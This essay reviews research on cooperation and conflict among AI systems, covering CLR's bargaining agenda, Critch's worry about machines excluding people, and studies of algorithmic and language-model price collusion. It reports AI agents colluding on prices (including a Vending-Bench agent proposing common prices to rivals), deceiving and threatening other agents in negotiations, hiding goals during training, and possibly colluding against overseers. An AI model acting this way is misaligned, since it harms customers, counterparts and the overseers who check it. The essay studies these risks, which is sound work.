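But avoiding conflict isn't a complete goal either. Player 1 could avoid every conflict by always accepting Stravinsky, and a victim can avoid every fight by paying every extortionist. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements, DiGiovanni warns that attempts to reduce conflict can backfire by making agents demand more, which causes more conflict, or demand less, which makes them easier to exploit. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to avoid both problems by making failed bargaining less harmful while leaving demands unchanged,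 but they don't help the players choose a concert.

### Whether capable AI will solve the problem itself

AI systems that are smart enough to fight a catastrophic war may also be smart enough to avoid one. If they are not, people with capable and aligned AI assistants could solve the problem much better than researchers can today. Clifton accepted both points to some extent in the 2021 update. He agreed that cooperation is often useful to an agent whatever its goals, so superintelligent systems will often find ways to cooperate.

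He nevertheless gave several reasons to start early. Alignment might fail before anyone has good assistants to ask. Developers might jump straight to very capable systems instead of first building a series of helpful ones. Competition might leave too little time to think. Finally, even aligned systems will have to bargain over the design of their successors, and might lock in habits that make later bargaining fail. This last reason is the most persuasive, because even if capable assistants arrive when expected, they can't help with a decision that somebody has already made irreversible.

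In 2022 Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni examined the objection more systematically in a sequence of three posts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They asked when technical work on conflict would achieve something that other AI safety work wouldn't. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which introduces the sequence, gives two necessary conditions for this.

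One condition for work on avoiding conflict to be useful is that AGIs won't always avoid it by themselves. Some might prefer conflict to any available deal, or become able to fight before they are able to avoid fighting. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than another possible outcome. Much of this conflict would disappear if AGIs could make credible commitments and reveal private information. But the technology for this might be too risky to adopt during an early race for power, and some of it might be too hard to compute. Even perfect commitment and disclosure wouldn't by themselves fix the coordination failures in the game Bach or Stravinsky, or stop an AI that wants to cause harm.

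In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, gives some independent support for the first condition. Goldstein argues that problems of information and commitment are especially likely in a conflict between AI and people, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides analyse information differently. These problems may be less serious between two AI systems, particularly similar ones, so the argument supports the condition better for wars between AI and people than for wars between AI systems.

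The other condition is about intent alignment, which means that AI systems try to do what their overseers want. Either alignment must fail to prevent some conflicts that overseers don't endorse, or it must be possible to prevent conflict without alignment. Otherwise, researchers might as well just work on alignment.

Alignment might not be enough to reduce conflict if an AI misunderstands what its overseers want and a catastrophe leaves them unable to correct it. An AI could also gradually distort what its overseers want while helping them think about a negotiation. Alignment could be unnecessary if developers can make a misaligned system less inclined to fight. The last post, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), argues that developers could do this even if they can't predict the system's goals.

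Suppose a developer trains two systems side by side, and one of them can either raise its own score by 1 or lower the other's by 2. Rewarding each system for its own score teaches it to raise that score, while keeping only the system with the higher score teaches it to lower its rival's. The second method is more likely to produce spite whatever goals the systems end up with, so the developer can avoid that method without knowing those goals in advance. The developer would have to do this early, before a system understands its training well enough to behave as expected while hiding its goals.

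The sequence made CLR's case narrower and easier to check. Clifton and his coauthors recommended leaving to future AI assistants any questions those assistants could answer. They highlighted research on how to keep aligned AIs from locking in disastrous bargaining decisions and on what makes AI systems want conflict. They acknowledged that the real disagreements were about quantities, such as how likely the various conflicts are and how much research could reduce them, but did not estimate these. They mentioned in a footnote that better cooperation might help AIs collude at people's expense, but left this outside the scope of the sequence.

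### What CLR worked on later

CLR's research in 2025 and 2026 roughly followed those two directions, though the organisation changed a good deal. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. In February, the new research director and managing director, Taylor and Cook (2025), wrote in *2025 Plans* that CLR would focus on building expertise and working relationships with AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider safety community. They wanted most of its research to be empirical and easy for outsiders to assess.

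According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had settled on two main topics by the end of the year: safe Pareto improvements, which continue its work on bargaining, and "model personas", the characters that language models seem to adopt. CLR staff had helped discover emergent misalignment, in which a model trained only to write insecure code also starts giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. They also led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, then removes it before people use the model. The model shows much less of the behaviour than it would after ordinary training.

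CLR studies personas because it considers malicious ones an especially worrying alignment failure from the perspective of s-risks. This research bears on where a desire for conflict comes from, but its link to catastrophic conflict is still speculative. A chatbot that gives cruel advice after unusual training isn't much evidence about how a far more powerful system would bargain.

Both topics remained the main research of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2026. CLR's *Research* page says that the 2020 agenda is still influential, especially for the work on safe Pareto improvements, but that a list of priority areas from the same year is outdated. For 2026, CLR planned to turn its work on safe Pareto improvements into concrete requests to AI companies. Its hiring plans leaned towards empirical work, with one to three new researchers on personas. It also wanted to hire someone for "strategic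 readiness", which includes studying how its own interventions might make s-risks worse. This is considerably more attention than Clifton gave the downsides of his research programme in 2020, when he covered them in five sentences.

The 2025 review also describes unpublished research on whether training AI on constant-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, makes it spiteful in other situations. Dafoe and colleagues complained in 2020 that AI researchers spent too much effort on such games. If the training does cause spite, that will be a stronger reason to avoid these games than the one Dafoe and colleagues gave. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which grew out of their 2020 paper, helped fund the research.

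## Whether cooperation among machines harms those left out

Dafoe and Clifton both wanted AI systems to get better at cooperating, though for different reasons. Critch was much less enthusiastic, as his rating of multi-agent reinforcement learning suggests. He gave it 2 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, by which he meant preventing AI from causing human extinction or something equally bad.

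### Why Critch expected so little

Critch thought companies would mostly use this research to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger society. He considered the projects most likely to help to be those that get agents to cooperate despite being trained separately and competing at their task. AI systems from different institutions will probably meet under such conditions, and a destructive conflict between them could harm people who had no part in it. Up to this point, Critch's reasoning is close to Clifton's.

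But he thought that even this research could make it easier for machines to cooperate without people. Even without any attack, people might gradually lose their say in how society runs, and machines that cooperate better and faster than they do might eventually replace them.

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score, but he valued cooperation between human institutions. He scored interpretability at 8 partly because he expected institutions that can understand each other's AI systems to cooperate more easily, and he thought this might turn out to be its most important use. He classified multi-agent reinforcement learning, by contrast, as a field with many machines and no people. He still recommended studying it, rating its educational value 6 out of 10, because researchers see firsthand how hard it is to make a group of agents behave well.

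### People as partners that machines can't verify

In their report ARCHES, Critch and Krueger treated both bad and good coordination between machines as possible dangers. Machines that coordinate badly might pollute or use up resources, and a war between AI systems could leave an environment in which people can't survive. Machines that coordinate unexpectedly well might be able to bargain collectively with states or powerful corporations, and an unexpected coalition of AI systems could permanently take power away from people.

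ARCHES gives three reasons why a person might lose their place in an economy full of AI systems. The person may be too slow, may make worse decisions, or may be harder to trust because nobody can inspect a human mind as they can inspect a program. The last reason comes from research, to which Critch had contributed, showing that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma by proving what the other will do before they act. Critch and Krueger worried that a highly collaborative machine economy might shut people out because they can't publish their source code to prove that they are trustworthy.

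Suppose, for example, that an AI-run firm needs a supplier. A machine supplier would earn the firm 10 and can prove that it will deliver. A human supplier is better at the job and would earn the firm 12, but can't prove that they will deliver, and the firm would lose 20 if they didn't. If the firm thinks the human has a 90% chance of delivering, hiring the human is worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 20 = 8.8 on average. That is less than 10, so the firm picks the machine. The human gets the contract only if the firm puts that chance above about 94%.

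The human may be perfectly reliable and still lose the contract. The firm has broken no promise and made no secret agreement, and a careful human manager would have made the same choice.

Critch and Krueger suggested looking for "human-compatible equilibria", meaning roles in which nobody has much incentive to replace a person with a machine. They gave the trivial example of a game that rewards only players who can show they are human. They also thought that coordination methods would be considerably safer if a person could be one of the parties, but the methods of 2020 didn't seem well suited to this. The search for human-compatible equilibria might itself teach developers how to build populations of AI systems that get on well with each other but badly with people.

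### What the replies disputed

In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked what would go wrong if developers could reliably make one AI system do what one person wants. Firms and governments could then use AI much as individuals do, and AI systems that represent people could deal with each other in markets and democracies. On this view, people aren't left out, because each has a representative. Having a representative would help the human supplier if a machine did the work, but a machine can't easily prove that the person it represents will deliver.

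Critch argued that giving everybody a more powerful assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might only speed up its progress towards a bad outcome. He wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users, which meant being transparent, and beneficial and fair in ways others could recognise. In his estimate, the largest share of existential risk came from problems other than individual systems failing to do what their users or creators want.

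Rohin Shah's draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter covered Critch's warning in half a sentence, noting that research on cooperative agents "carries its own risks". Shah disagreed with Critch about priorities: he was more optimistic that ordinary governance would be adequate, and more worried about alignment. Neither he nor Christiano discussed whether better cooperation between machines would leave people out.

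Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, comes closest to that question in a bracketed remark, which says that if the alignment of individual AI systems is flawed, it might be better for them to be bad at coordination. If Kosoy is right, whether cooperative skill is good for people depends on how well developers have solved alignment.

### Pricing algorithms that learned to punish

It would be hard to test in a laboratory whether a machine economy would leave people out, but economists have studied a simpler kind of outsider, the customers of firms that let algorithms set their prices. *Open Problems* cited the best-known of these studies, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which had two simple learning algorithms compete in a simulated market.

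The algorithms used Q-learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run value of every price in every situation, where a situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, so the table has 3,375 cells. After each round, the algorithm updates the cell for the price it has just charged:

new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best value in the new situation)

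The learning rate *α* was 0.15 in the main experiment, and *δ* is the weight on the future. Suppose a cell holds 10, the seller makes a profit of 1, the best cell in the new situation holds 12, and *δ* is 0.95. The new value is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (1 + 0.95 × 12) = 10.36. A price can therefore get a high value because of the situations it leads to, even if it earns little immediately. The algorithm picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest value.

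In the simulated market, customers choose between two similar products or buy neither. Each product costs 1 to make. If the sellers compete in a single round, both charge about 1.47, and if they maximise their joint profit, both charge about 1.92. The algorithms had none of this information and couldn't communicate, but over 1,000 runs their profits were, on average, 85% of the way from the competitive level to the fully collusive one. With other learning settings, the figure was between 70% and 90%.

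In nearly a fifth of the runs where both sellers settled on the same price, that price was 1.78, about 21% above the competitive level. The model's demand formula gives the effect on buyers, here per 100 potential customers:

| | Price | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | 1.47 | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| **A common learned price** | 1.78 | 64.6 | 44.0 | 108.6 |
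| **Full collusion** | 1.92 | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

At 1.78, buyers lose 27.5 and the sellers gain 20. As in the earlier example of two sellers who stop competing, the outsiders lose more than the cooperators gain.

High prices don't prove collusion, since an algorithm that learns badly may also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked for a system of rewards and punishments that made undercutting costly. Once the algorithms had settled down, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other then cut its own price, in one example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut left the seller that made it worse off, typically by 3–4% of its long-run profit.

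Two further tests support this interpretation. Algorithms without memory, which can't punish a rival, set almost competitive prices. So did algorithms that put little weight on the future, since later punishment hardly affects their choices. With the discount factor *δ* at 0.35, profits rose only 16% of the way from the competitive level to the collusive one, not far above the 12% that the coarse grid of prices alone could produce.

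Adding firms weakened collusion but didn't end it. The 85% figure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It also fell below 60% when a second firm entered and left the market at random.

The main practical objection was that the algorithms learned slowly. With middling settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to stabilize, which would take about 19 months if they changed prices once a minute and more than 2,300 years if they changed them once a day. They began to raise prices much earlier than that, but a firm would still have had to accept a long period of nearly random prices. When Dafoe and colleagues cited the study, it was good evidence that simple algorithms can learn to collude, but weaker evidence that firms would use them.

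### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was a machine.

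The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A firm could therefore raise its prices with a sentence that looks like ordinary business advice, without intending to collude.

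To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes for mentions of price wars. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned them, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. They then rewound runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had with its original notes. This is better evidence than the count because it shows that such notes can cause higher prices. But with so few mentions of price wars in the original runs, it is less clear how much of the original effect they explain.

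These runs date from the winter of 2023–24. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, and for auctions. Language models can also collude without agreeing on a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided up the market between them.

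A more blatant case, though known from only one report about one model, came from Vending-Bench, a test in which AI agents run simulated vending machines. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". Competition law is better prepared for this because it typically targets explicit agreements, and a written proposal is easier to prosecute than two sellers who learn not to undercut each other.

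### When the high prices break down

Fish and colleagues mostly paired an agent with a copy of itself. Real competitors differ, and in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which differences affect collusion. Their sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and had access to their own sales and profits but not the demand formula. The researchers instructed "patient" sellers to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" ones to focus on immediate profit.

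| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two short-sighted** | about 0% |
| **Two patient** | 22% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10% |
| **Two patient, one with less market data** | 7% |
| **One patient, one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning** | 8% |
| **One patient, one Q-learning algorithm that has stopped learning** | 2% |
| **Two patient, one a larger model than the other** | 21% |
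| **Three patient** | 36% |
| **Four patient** | 11% |
| **Five patient** | 3% |

Most of these results fit the theory of repeated games. A short-sighted seller is barely deterred by the prospect of a price war and can't credibly threaten one. A seller that can't see its competitor's past prices has no basis for deciding when to punish. The Q-learning algorithms instead failed because they couldn't interpret the language model's high prices as an offer to cooperate.

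Three sellers raised prices further than two did, although they took longer, so adding one competitor doesn't reliably keep prices down. Sellers of unequal ability took much longer to reach a final price, but that price was barely lower. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market where, as in the earlier one, two sellers offer an identical product and the cheaper seller gets every customer. They first ran seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 pairings for 10 million rounds. In 25 of the pairings, prices ended close to cost. The main exception was an algorithm called UCB, which kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself. This suggests that learning algorithms don't collude in general, though it doesn't contradict Calvano and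 colleagues, because Q-learning wasn't among the seven and the market was different.

Language-model agents that set a price every round, after reading a list of both sellers' recent prices, kept prices high even in this market. Other agents read only a summary of past results and chose probabilities for different prices, which a program used for the next 25 rounds. When two of these agents competed, prices fell towards cost. Failed attempts at a high price led them to try lower ones, and they had no simple way to signal that they would keep a price high.

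The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which feature made the difference. The competitive agents also don't guarantee low prices when they face the other type. When an agent of the first type faced one that couldn't see its rival's prices, the first sometimes held its price high while the second learned to stay just below it, so both could charge well above cost. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that hiding data from one seller lowered prices, so restricting data may help in some markets and do little in others.

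Sellers also have a reason to adopt language models. Both language model designs earned more than standard learning algorithms, which spend many rounds experimenting while the language model exploits them. Most of this advantage disappeared against algorithms that learn from a rival's prices as well as their own profits.

### From simulated markets to real ones

All of these experiments leave out much of what happens in a real market, where new firms can enter when prices are high, large customers can bargain, and managers can overrule the software. Nobody yet has good field data on language models that set prices. Keppo and colleagues explain that this is because firms have only recently begun to use them. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the early users of generative AI for pricing.

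Some field evidence comes from older software. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and others of German petrol retailing, which the 2025 report on multi-agent risks also uses as a case study. The study found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only when all the local competitors had adopted it. One would expect this pattern if the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other, since an algorithm can't do that alone. If they had merely become better at predicting demand, a station should have gained even when its neighbours didn't use an algorithm.

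Fish and colleagues also cite Adams and others (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence of collusion, because the software may have helped firms charge each customer closer to the most that customer would pay, or firms whose markups were already growing may have been more likely to buy it.

The experiments are better evidence about which market conditions to look for. Two or three sellers with similar software and long horizons, who can see all of each other's prices, are a worse sign for customers than five sellers with different systems. Similar software may be common, because only a few companies make the leading language models. Keppo and colleagues found that their agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, but a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to add them. Bichler and colleagues warn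 competition authorities that checking the model and the prompt isn't enough, because the same model can raise prices or compete depending on how the firm deploys it.

### Collusion as one of three failures

*Open Problems* discusses collusion in a paragraph near the end. By 2025, collusion had become one of the main categories in the field. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

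*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. In one of the report's experiments, a model trained on American driving rules and another trained on Indian ones had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. *Conflict* happens when agents have different goals and reach an outcome that leaves room for a Pareto improvement. This is close to Clifton's cooperation failure. *Collusion* happens when agents cooperate against people's wishes in a competitive setting, such as a market.

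The report's categories combine the concerns of both agendas, and its coauthors include Clifton and three people who had written *Open Problems* (Hughes, Larson and Leibo). *Open Problems* had already discussed undesirable cooperation, so Hammond and colleagues are a little unfair to it when they say that their report differs from earlier agendas in doing so. Dafoe and colleagues treated collusion as a side effect of a skill that they expected to do more good than harm, while Hammond and colleagues treat it as a failure that researchers should detect and prevent. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems become more capable, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse.

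*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) follows the 2025 report and defines collusion as AI agents cooperating "in an undesired manner". This definition is broader than the one economists use. Calvano and colleagues required a system of rewards and punishments for behavior to count as collusion, and tested for it. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" to mean that learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without a human designing them to do so. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. The broader definition has the advantage of covering harms outside markets, such as AI systems exchanging hidden messages. But somebody has to decide which cooperation is undesired, and sellers and their customers would disagree.

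The broad definition also covers collusion against overseers, which the 2020 paper left out and Hammond and colleagues list among their safety concerns. The pricing experiments are weak evidence about schemes in which AI systems check each other. Two very different kinds of algorithm failed to collude, but a large and a small language model eventually did, though much more slowly than two equal models. A difference in size alone is therefore probably not enough to keep the checks independent. However, a pricing game is very different from a plot against an overseer, and the sellers had instructions to make money, not to check each other.

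The report mentions exclusion indirectly, listing "agentic inequality" among its ethical issues and noting that a lack of trust can prevent gains between people and AI systems. But the human supplier who loses a contract to a machine doesn't fit any of its three kinds of failure. The firm and the machine didn't miscoordinate. There was no conflict in the report's sense, because any other choice would have left the machine supplier worse off. And it wasn't collusion, because people generally want firms to trade with suppliers they can trust. Measures against collusion wouldn't help the human either, because if regulators made the AI-run firms compete harder, each firm would have even more reason to choose the supplier that can prove it will deliver.

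## Whether cooperative ability can grow without coercive ability

If every skill that helps agents cooperate were just as useful for threats and lies, research on cooperation would also help extortionists. Dafoe and colleagues hoped that some skills are much more useful for cooperation than for coercion. At the end of their discussion of downsides, they asked which skills these are and suggested several candidates: talk that a listener can ignore, trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that verifies observations, and commitments that several parties have to agree to. They gave each candidate a sentence at most and claimed only that it was plausible.

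### The candidates and how they can fail

Cheap talk is communication that is free to send and binds nobody. Suppose a seller's agent tells a buyer's agent whether a used machine works, and half of such machines do. The buyer gains 10 from buying a working machine and loses 20 from buying a broken one. Buying blindly loses 5 on average, so without a message the buyer doesn't buy and gets 0. If the seller passes off a share *L* of the broken machines as working, a buyer who follows the seller's advice gets 5 − 10*L* on average. This beats not buying as long as *L* is below one half, and above that the buyer can ignore the advice. A buyer who knows how often the seller lies is therefore never worse off for having the channel.

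A buyer who misjudges the seller has no such protection. A buyer who believes that *L* is 0.2 when it is really 0.9 expects to gain 3 but loses 4. Language models seem to make this mistake often. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. The first assistant got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs when it was instructed to negotiate fairly, compared with 69.7% when it was instructed to deceive. The second assistant could have ignored what the first told it, but usually did not.

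A mediator makes choices for players who delegate to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the plan could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If Player 2 delegates, Player 1 gets −1 by delegating too, −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating without the mediator. If Player 2 doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result for Player 1 as defecting. Delegating therefore never leaves Player 1 worse off than acting alone, and the same is true for Player 2.

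The two sellers who wanted to charge 60 could use the same plan. A shared pricing service, acting as the mediator, would charge 60 for both if both sign up, and 20 for a seller who signs up alone. Once one seller has joined, the other earns 800 by joining and nothing by staying out. Customers are worse off because the sellers can fully trust the mediator.

Reputation discourages cheating. A seller who could gain 50 by cheating stays honest if a bad rating would cost more than 50 in later sales. But anyone who can post a bad rating can also threaten to post one. If the rating would cost the seller 200, a customer can demand a refund of up to 200 for not posting it, however good the product was. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude models hardly ever made threats, but when they did, they threatened a negative review or report about the other agent.

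Hardware that verifies claims, such as a tamper-proof recorder in a self-driving car, makes true statements believable without lending credibility to false ones. That would help the buyer of the used machine a great deal, but it would also help a threatener prove that a weapon exists and a cartel catch cheats. In the earlier example of sellers who meet repeatedly, the agreement to charge 60 held if the chance *p* of another round was at least about one half, assuming each seller notices a price cut at once. If a seller mistakes the first round of missing sales for a slump, a cheat earns about 1,600 twice before the price war starts, or 1,600 × (1 + *p*) on average. The agreement then holds only if *p* is at least about 0.71. A trustworthy record of prices would expose the cut at once and bring the threshold back to about one half.

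*Multilateral* commitments, such as contracts, take effect only when all the parties agree. They look like the strongest candidate because nobody would willingly agree to be threatened. One weakness is that sellers can use such contracts to run a cartel. If the contract sets a fine of 1,000 for undercutting, a seller who cheats ends up with about 600 instead of 800, so both keep the price at 60. Courts usually refuse to enforce such contracts, but a contract written as self-enforcing software doesn't need a court.

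Contracts can also support threats. In Clifton's threat game, the target could safely refuse because carrying out the threat would cost the threatener 1. But if the threatener signs a contract promising to pay an accomplice 2 if it backs down, backing down costs more than carrying out the threat, so the target gives in and loses 4. This works only if the accomplice would insist on the money. The contract is multilateral because both parties agreed to it, but the target, the one agent it harms, never signed it. Requiring consent from everyone affected would rule out such contracts, but that requirement would be very hard to follow when a decision affects thousands of customers.

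### Trying the mechanisms on language models

Several of these mechanisms help language models cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. Each model was told to maximise its own points. For mediators and contracts, the players proposed designs, voted on them, and played under the winning one. Scores are scaled so that 0 is what players get if they all defect and 1 is what they get if they all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more points became more common.

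| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After higher earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with records of partners' partners** | 0.23 | not calculated |
| **Reputation, with partners' own records only** | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, a simple strategy can sustain full cooperation under most of these mechanisms, so the differences in results show how well the models used each one. Reputation did badly partly because the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

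Tewolde and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that favours multilateral commitments. Unilateral promises of side payments alone don't bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so later researchers have studied payments that both sides must accept. But contracts that required acceptance still led to unequal payoffs. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, which is more than a player gets from full cooperation and so must have come at its partners' expense, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56.

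The experiment leaves the original question open because it measures only how much cooperation a mechanism produces. Showing a bias towards cooperation would also require measuring how much coercion the mechanism makes possible and comparing the two. None of the four games includes a bystander who can lose out or a separate move for making threats. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could aid collusion and recommend caution.

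### How the question became policy

On 10 March 2022, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin gave an online seminar for the Cooperative AI Foundation. According to the foundation's announcement, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), they argued that the foundation should focus on skills that reliably improve social welfare and avoid those that are "dangerously dual-use", an approach they called "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". Clifton was then a research analyst at the foundation and also worked for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

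The Cooperative AI Foundation adopted this idea. It says in its mission text that it wants significant progress on capabilities that raise social welfare in many environments, *relative to* progress on capabilities that also help to deceive, manipulate or disempower others. It links to the seminar for details.

"Relative to" can refer to a difference or a ratio. Suppose one project would add 10 to social welfare through better cooperation and subtract 3 through better coercion, while another would add 4 and subtract nothing. The first has the larger net benefit, but the second has the better ratio of benefit to harm. A funder who expects coercion to do ordinary damage might choose the first, and one who fears a catastrophic threat might choose the second. The mission text doesn't settle which choice is right.

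*Back-fire Risks*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, has students read Clifton's short section on downsides and then states that what differential development would look like in cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer". It compares the problem to seat belts, whose importance might have been hard to predict before the first car accidents. It also goes further than Dafoe and colleagues by describing essentially every capability that gives influence over others as dual-use. If that is right, there may be few purely cooperative skills. The course advises considering the risks whenever choosing a project or deciding whether to publish, asking colleagues who care about safety, and erring on the side of caution because publication is often irreversible.

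That advice depends heavily on the judgement of the people who follow it. A researcher who has spent two years on a better commitment device is not the best judge of whether to publish it, and colleagues in the same field may share the researcher's optimism.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also funds research on the question itself. It gave Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, 639,830 Swedish kronor (roughly $65,000) for a project on coercive capabilities in 2025 and 2026. The foundation says the project aims to find practical ways to measure these capabilities and to model the risks at different levels of them. An earlier list of the foundation's grants includes $500,000 for Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, where some of the research for *CoopEval* took place. Setting up a laboratory naturally takes a larger grant than an early-career project,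 but the difference still gives some sense of how new the work on coercion is. Much more money may now go to the risks of interaction between AI systems. The joint funding call of June 2026 offered awards of up to $300,000 or $1 million, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a description of one of its high-priority funding areas, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks applicants to distinguish a system's *capabilities* (what it can do) from its *propensities* (what it tends to do). It also invites research on whether differential development is possible at all.

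The distinction between the ability to coerce and the willingness to do so matters because a simple behavioural test measures them together. Suppose one model makes threats in 5% of the cases where it has the chance, and they work 60% of the time. Another always makes threats, but they work only 3% of the time. Both succeed through threats in 3% of cases, so they look equally safe. But if somebody retrains the first model to make threats at every chance, its rate rises to 60%, while the second model already does this and succeeds only 3% of the time.

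Smith and colleagues ran into this problem when they instructed agents to coerce. In tests where one agent had to approve another's work, the instruction raised approvals by about 6 percentage points overall, but by 15 points in runs where the agent tried to coerce. They suspect the 15-point figure overstates the effect of trying, because those runs are not a random sample. Much of the gap between the two figures came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused in 95% of its runs, and those refusals don't show what it could do if it were willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly all of their runs, and often used a tool that put a named person at greater risk of harm.

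Developers could also pursue differential progress by shaping a model's propensities. Teaching a model to make believable promises may unavoidably teach it to make believable threats, but developers may still be able to train it not to make threats. The large differences between models suggest that training strongly affects such propensities. The foundation also gave £74,344 to Mia Taylor of the Center on Long-Term Risk to study how models acquire goals that concern others, such as spite. This approach protects people from a model that its developer has trained well and still controls. It protects them much less from someone who can retrain the model or choose another that makes threats more readily.

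### Measuring cooperative intelligence

Clifton and Martin said that knowing whether progress is differential requires a rigorous way to define and measure cooperative intelligence, and they presented early work on both. Several definitions have circulated since. *Cooperative AI*, a beginner's guide by a staff member, treats one as the most useful: the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many environments and with many other agents. Under this definition, getting rich by extortion doesn't make an agent cooperatively intelligent, but an agent could score highly and still be an excellent extortionist when it chose to be.

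Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), including Clifton, turned a similar idea into a contest in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They started from a well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and added a wide range of partners. Entrants built agents for five simulated social settings, including haggling, choosing a pub with friends and organising workers. The final scenarios were new to the agents. In some, most of the group used the same strategy as the agent, which tested whether its cooperation could survive a few outsiders. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the group's habits.

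The agents did moderately well at negotiation and badly where they had to persuade others or enforce norms. This is awkward for differential progress, because persuasion and enforcement are among the skills most easily used for harm. An entrant who improved them would probably rise in the rankings, but the contest couldn't show whether the agent had also become better at coercion. Its designers deliberately chose scenarios where an agent does well only by finding mutual gains, which is a sensible way to measure cooperation but leaves out situations where coercion is rewarded.

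### Punishment without much skill

Dafoe and colleagues thought that some abilities, including punishment, might be impossible to separate from cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested punishment with groups of seven language-model agents over 15 rounds. Each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. If all seven share a pool, each token contributed earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only about 0.23 to the contributor, so an agent earns the most by contributing nothing and still taking its share. Agents could also join a group that allowed sanctions, where they could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

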